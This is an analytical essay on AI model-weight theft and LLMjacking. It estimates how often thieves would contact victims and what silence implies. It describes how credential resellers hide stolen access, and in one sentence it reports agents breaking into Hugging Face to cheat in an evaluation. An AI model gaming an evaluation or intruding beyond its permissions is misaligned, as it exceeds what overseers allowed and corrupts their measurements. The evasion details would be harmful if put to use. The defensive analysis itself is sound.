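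Whittaker reported in November, in *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach*, that no known criminal group had taken credit for the theft. UA.News repeated this after the full count of Uber's drivers was out. Whittaker also notes that an extortion gang had taken credit for a theft from Uber Freight, the company's trucking unit, earlier in the same year, 2026.

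| Case | Theft or intrusion | Company knew | Attacker spoke | Demand or listing as first sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, code and weights | By October 2022 | No date given | No demand reported | Not known |
| Fireworks AI, misuse of credentials | By 6 October 2026 | 6 October 2026 | No demand reported | Contradicted |
| Fireworks AI, incomplete models | October 2026 | By 9 November 2026, from its investigation | No demand reported | Contradicted |
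| Fireworks AI, development machines | 24 October 2026 | 24 October 2026 | No demand reported | Contradicted |
| Uber, data held by Fireworks | 7 October 2026 | 9 October 2026, from Fireworks | No demand reported | Contradicted |
| Notion, data held by Fireworks | October 2026 | 2 November 2026, from Fireworks | No demand reported | Contradicted |

A private demand to Fireworks could still become public. If the demand arrived before the investigators found the damage, it would change the grade for the incomplete models.

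### Making money without a demand

Fireworks attributes the early October intrusion to a well-known criminal group (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The group makes its money from LLMjacking, the use or resale of other people's paid access to AI models. The security company Sysdig coined the term in May 2024.

Google's analysts and Mandiant published a report on the practice on 2 November 2026. They saw single incidents with fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and some organisations ran up $1 million in charges before they cut the intruders off. In this trade, one group breaks into companies and steals their credentials, and another runs what the analysts call an LLM mixer, which pools the stolen access and resells it to subscribers.

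One mixer, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it presents as the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). A supplier that provides Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, as much as 16,000 Jet Night subscribers pay in a month. Jet Night can charge less than the usage costs because the victims of the key theft pay for it.

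Thieves were careful at first with two keys that leaked through hosting platforms in the autumn of 2026. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz traced the keys and found that somebody tested each one with a single request within 30 minutes of gaining access. The first key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day, which Wiz takes to be checks that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, the thieves made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The second key went unused for a week before one address made 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours.

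Mixers can also hide by using many accounts lightly. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* described one in early 2025 that held 55 API keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek alone. The mixer spread its customers' requests across those keys so that no single account holder would see an alarming bill.

An extortion demand would ruin a group's profits from stolen keys, because a host tells its customers to replace their keys as soon as it learns of the theft. Northflank, another of the hosts attacked that autumn, did so on 30 October. A group that profits from stolen keys therefore has a reason to keep quiet about everything else it took in the same break-in, including weights.

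Income from resale can also compare well with income from extortion. Coveware's median payment in the second quarter of 2026 was $150,000, and 15% of victims of data-theft extortion paid. Multiplying the two gives roughly $22,500 per attempt, which a mixer with 375 subscribers takes in a month. The comparison is crude because the median covers all of Coveware's cases, an extortionist would ask far more of an AI developer than they would ask of the average victim, and the mixer's income is counted before it pays its suppliers. But it shows why a criminal who has broken into an AI company might not bother to send an extortion demand.

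Victims of LLMjacking eventually find out from their bills, but the theft of model weights does not show up on the owner's bill. If the thief runs the weights on hijacked processors, a third company pays. LB.ua's *FT* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that criminals and state-linked groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and installed their own AI models there. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* describes an intruder who applied for a larger allowance of graphics processors in the victim's name. The company that pays for the processors may notice the cost, but it has no reason to suspect that the model running on them belongs to someone else.

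### What each kind of thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, sorts attackers into five levels by capability. Amateurs are at the first level, and professionals looking for an easy opportunity are at the second. Crime syndicates and insiders share the third. The fourth covers routine operations by the institutions with the strongest hacking abilities, mostly states, and the fifth covers their top-priority operations.

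The levels measure ability, not motive, but the two are connected. Amateurs often want to be noticed, syndicates want to be paid, and spies want to keep their access. A developer that improves its security will therefore shut out the noisier thieves first. It will suffer fewer thefts, but a larger share of them will be quiet, so the absence of an extortion demand or leak is less reassuring at a well-defended company than at a poorly defended one.

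Motive has to be added separately. A single thief can also have more than one, or sell the files to someone with another.

| Thief | Gain from speaking | Gain from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | A ransom | Time to copy more before the demand |
| Reseller | Buyers, if it advertises | A product that the owner doesn't know to look for |
| Publicity seeker | An audience | Continued access |
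| Competitor | None | Years of research without the cost |
| Insider | Money or revenge | A job, and freedom from arrest |
| State | Rarely any | A model to use and study, and a way back in |

Thieves who want publicity are the most likely to reveal a theft, though they may not tell the victim directly. In 2026 a hacker broke into Suno, which makes an AI music generator, and revealed that the company had trained on millions of copyrighted songs taken from sites such as YouTube Music. The theft also exposed Suno's source code, according to the OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026). A thief who wants to embarrass a company would defeat that purpose by accepting a ransom for silence.

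Some enthusiasts prefer to keep the access they gain. In April 2026, members of a private chat channel got into Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* relays Bloomberg's account that they got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. They used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor and information from a leak at another company. According to Fortune (2026), they then used the model continuously for harmless tasks and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access.

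The group had access to the model but not its weights, so the case is only a partial guide to weight theft. One might have expected the group to boast, but they seem to have kept quiet because boasting would have ended their access. The public learned of the access from journalists. A group with a copy of the weights would have less to fear from being found out, because Anthropic could not switch the copy off.

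A competitor that stole a rival's weights would have good reason to stay silent, since using them openly would invite a lawsuit. It may also not need the weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of extracting Claude's abilities by questioning it through networks of accounts, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). This method produces an imitation of the model rather than a copy, but it requires no break-in and leaves traces in the developer's own usage logs.

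An insider who makes an extortion demand risks being identified. If only 20 people could read a checkpoint and the demand quotes from it, the police have just 20 suspects. The risk falls as more people have access. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the 40 companies that Anthropic had let in. An insider who takes a copy to a new employer has no reason to publicize the theft.

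States are probably the least likely thieves to reveal that they have stolen model weights. In Mandiant's espionage cases, which are not specific to AI, intruders go unnoticed for a median of 122 days. According to ITmedia, Google's analysts wrote in September 2026 that state spies and data-theft groups are now targeting companies' own models and training data, as well as the prompts and reference material that make the models useful. A state might leak stolen weights to embarrass a foreign company, but that would also give the model to the state's own rivals.

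An intruder also might not be a person. OpenAI explained that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to find answers that would let them cheat in an evaluation. An agent with that aim has no reason to make an extortion demand.

### Reasons to expect a demand

Leading AI developers are very attractive targets for extortion. Even Fireworks, which is a host and not one of the largest developers, was worth $17.5 billion in July 2026 and was discussing a new investment at up to $40 billion when it disclosed the second breach. A ransom of $10 million would be less than 0.1% of the July figure. A company that is raising money also has a strong reason to avoid bad news. Not every AI company is so rich, though. Zeabur, one of the smaller hosts attacked that autumn, announced it would close because of the incident.

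The developer would also be unusually afraid of what someone could do with a powerful model without its safeguards. If it believed that publication would endanger lives, it might pay to protect other people, as the law firms among Coveware's clients did. An extortionist can also easily make a demand over weights believable, because a short excerpt is enough to confirm it.

Many thieves would have no better use for stolen weights than extortion. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs a terabyte of fast memory just to load, which takes at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each, working together. Serving many customers takes more. An intruder who came for passwords and happened to copy a checkpoint may have neither the machines nor the skill to run it, but could still demand a ransom by email.

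Some thieves would want fame. Lapsus$ had tens of thousands of followers when it stole drivers and chip designs. The weights of a famous model would draw a far larger audience, and a group that wanted that audience would probably not keep the theft secret for long.

How often a developer would be warned depends on what share of the thieves who reach its weights would be extortionists or show-offs. The arguments above are good ones about those two groups, but they provide little evidence about that share.

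### Reasons to expect silence

An extortion gang usually threatens to publish what it stole. Publishing a company's personnel records loses the gang little, because few people would have paid much for them, but publishing the weights of a leading model gives away something the gang could have sold many times over. The developer may guess this and doubt the threat. The gang can threaten to sell the weights instead, but it could make that sale without contacting the developer first.

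Stolen weights keep their value if the thief uses them quietly. Stolen keys are a poor product because the owner can revoke them. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably after victims found the break-ins, and LB.ua reports that some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks an account. Nobody can revoke a copy of the weights. The developer also can't see what people ask the stolen copy or block dangerous requests, as it can on its own service. A mixer with its own copy of a leading model could run a service that no victim could shut off, as long as nobody noticed where the model came from.

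The developer could eventually notice the theft, because the mixer's customers would recognise the model and its operators might boast about it to attract more customers. But most mixers already claim to offer the leading models, which they access with stolen keys, so one more seller making the same claim would attract little attention. A developer that investigated would probably look for a stolen key first.

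Cheap keys also make weight theft by ordinary criminals rarer. LB.ua reports discounts of up to 97% on stolen access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A criminal who only wants a strong model to write malicious code has little reason to steal a terabyte of files and find machines to run them on. Those who still steal weights are more likely to have a special reason, such as running the model without supervision, and thieves with such a reason tend to keep quiet.

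Prices may be rising, however. Average prices for AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. If developers get better at blocking stolen accounts, access will become even more expensive, and a copy of the weights, which nobody can block, will be worth more to a mixer.

Open models limit the price of older stolen weights. Anyone can legally use Kimi K3 without paying for the weights, so a stolen model that performs no better has almost no buyers, and its developer will not pay much to protect it either. The main effect is that a thief who holds a leading model has perhaps a year in which it is worth a great deal, and has to choose early between selling it quietly and asking for a ransom.

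Some thieves could do both, using the weights for several months and then sending a demand when newer models have made the weights less attractive. The developer would then learn of the theft only after the period when the warning mattered most.

Finally, announcing a theft attracts the police, who have made arrests in connection with both Lapsus$ and TeamPCP, two groups that advertised their thefts. A theft from a leading AI developer would interest intelligence agencies too. A thief who never contacts the victim gives investigators no messages, payment address or negotiating style to work from.

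A thief who has the weights of a current, closed model and can run them seems more likely to stay silent than to contact the developer. A thief who can't run them, or whose model is already out of date, is more likely to write to the developer. I expect the thief to tell the owner in well under a third of weight thefts, but there is very little evidence for any exact share.

### Training code is more likely to turn up

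The same argument leads to a different conclusion for training code, which is small and stored in many places. Amateurs and small gangs can therefore steal it, and they are the thieves who tend to advertise what they have taken.

TeamPCP publicly offered to sell what it described as Mistral AI's training code. There is no known comparable public offer, with a price and a proof sample, for a leading developer's model weights.

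Code is also harder to use quietly, because it produces nothing without data, processors and people who understand it. Those who have all three are mostly other AI developers, many of whom would refuse to touch stolen code. A thief who can't find a buyer among them can still use the keys, customers' names and embarrassing details in the files as leverage over the owner. Suno's code, for example, was damaging because of what it revealed about the company's training data.

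Some code thieves stay silent because, like UNC6395, they are after the credentials inside the code. An AI developer's code could include credentials for its checkpoint storage, and copying the code would then be the first step towards stealing the weights.

A listing that offers code therefore doesn't show that the weights are safe. The seller may not have found a way into the storage that holds them, or may have copied them and be holding back the more valuable files. NovelAI lost its code and weights together. At Fireworks, the intruder used credentials in evaluation jobs to reach datasets and incomplete models, and the second intrusion reached development machines, which often hold both code and checkpoints. A developer that finds its code on offer should immediately check for unauthorized access to its checkpoints, starting with every storage credential in the listed repositories.

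### What hearing nothing is worth

A developer that has received no demand can calculate how much this should reassure it, using the likelihood of a theft to begin with and the share of thieves who would have announced the theft by now.

Suppose 2,000 similar developers each have a 5% chance of having had their weights stolen (the 5% is invented for illustration). On average, that means 100 thefts. If 35% of thieves contact their victims, 35 of the 100 victims hear from the thief and 65 do not. Those 65 and the 1,900 developers that lost nothing make 1,965 that have heard nothing. The chance that any one of these has had its weights stolen is 65 in 1,965, or 3.3%.

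If only 10% of thieves announce the theft, 90 of the 100 victims hear nothing. The chance of a theft after silence is then 90 in 1,990, or 4.5%. If *p* is the chance of a theft before the silence and *s* is the share of thieves who announce it, the chance afterwards is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

| Share of thieves who speak | Chance of theft after silence, from 5% | Chance of theft after silence, from 20% |
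|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 18.4% |
| 35% | 3.3% | 14.0% |
| 51% | 2.5% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

If there is a 5% chance that a theft has occurred, hearing nothing from a thief would halve that chance only if just over half of all thieves made themselves known. The 35% figure is already an upper limit, and it covers thefts of every kind, many of them by criminals whose only use for the files was to threaten to publish them. The 10% row is probably closer for weights, though nobody has measured the rate.

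Silence is even less reassuring soon after a suspected theft. If 35% of thieves eventually announce themselves but only half of those have done so yet, the share to use is 17.5%, and the chance of a theft after silence is 4.2%. A developer that suspects a theft last week should use a share close to zero, because even in the Oracle campaign the extortionists waited 51 days. After a year of silence, it can use a share closer to 35%, unless the thief is waiting for the model to age.

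The calculation also assumes that a demand would reach the developer. The thief may instead write to the host or contractor it took the files from, or to a mailbox that nobody reads. If a quarter of demands never reach the developer, a 35% share falls to about 26%, and the chance of a theft after silence rises from 3.3% to 3.7%.

A search of the developer's own logs can provide much stronger evidence than the absence of an extortion demand or leak-site post. If the search would find 80% of thefts and it finds nothing, a 5% risk that the weights were stolen falls to 1.0%. The search has to cover the right systems for the right period, and 80% is a generous estimate where the logs go back only 90 days. But even a search that would find only half of all thefts is stronger evidence than silence when a third of thieves would announce the theft.

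Hearing nothing also changes which kind of thief is more likely. Suppose that states and competitors, who never announce a theft, commit 40 of the 100 thefts, and that criminals commit the other 60 and announce 35 of them. Of the 65 developers that were robbed and have heard nothing, 40, or 62%, were robbed by a state or a competitor, compared with 40% of all victims. A developer that has heard nothing is slightly less likely to have been robbed, but if it has been, the thief is more likely to be one that can run the model and intends to keep using it.
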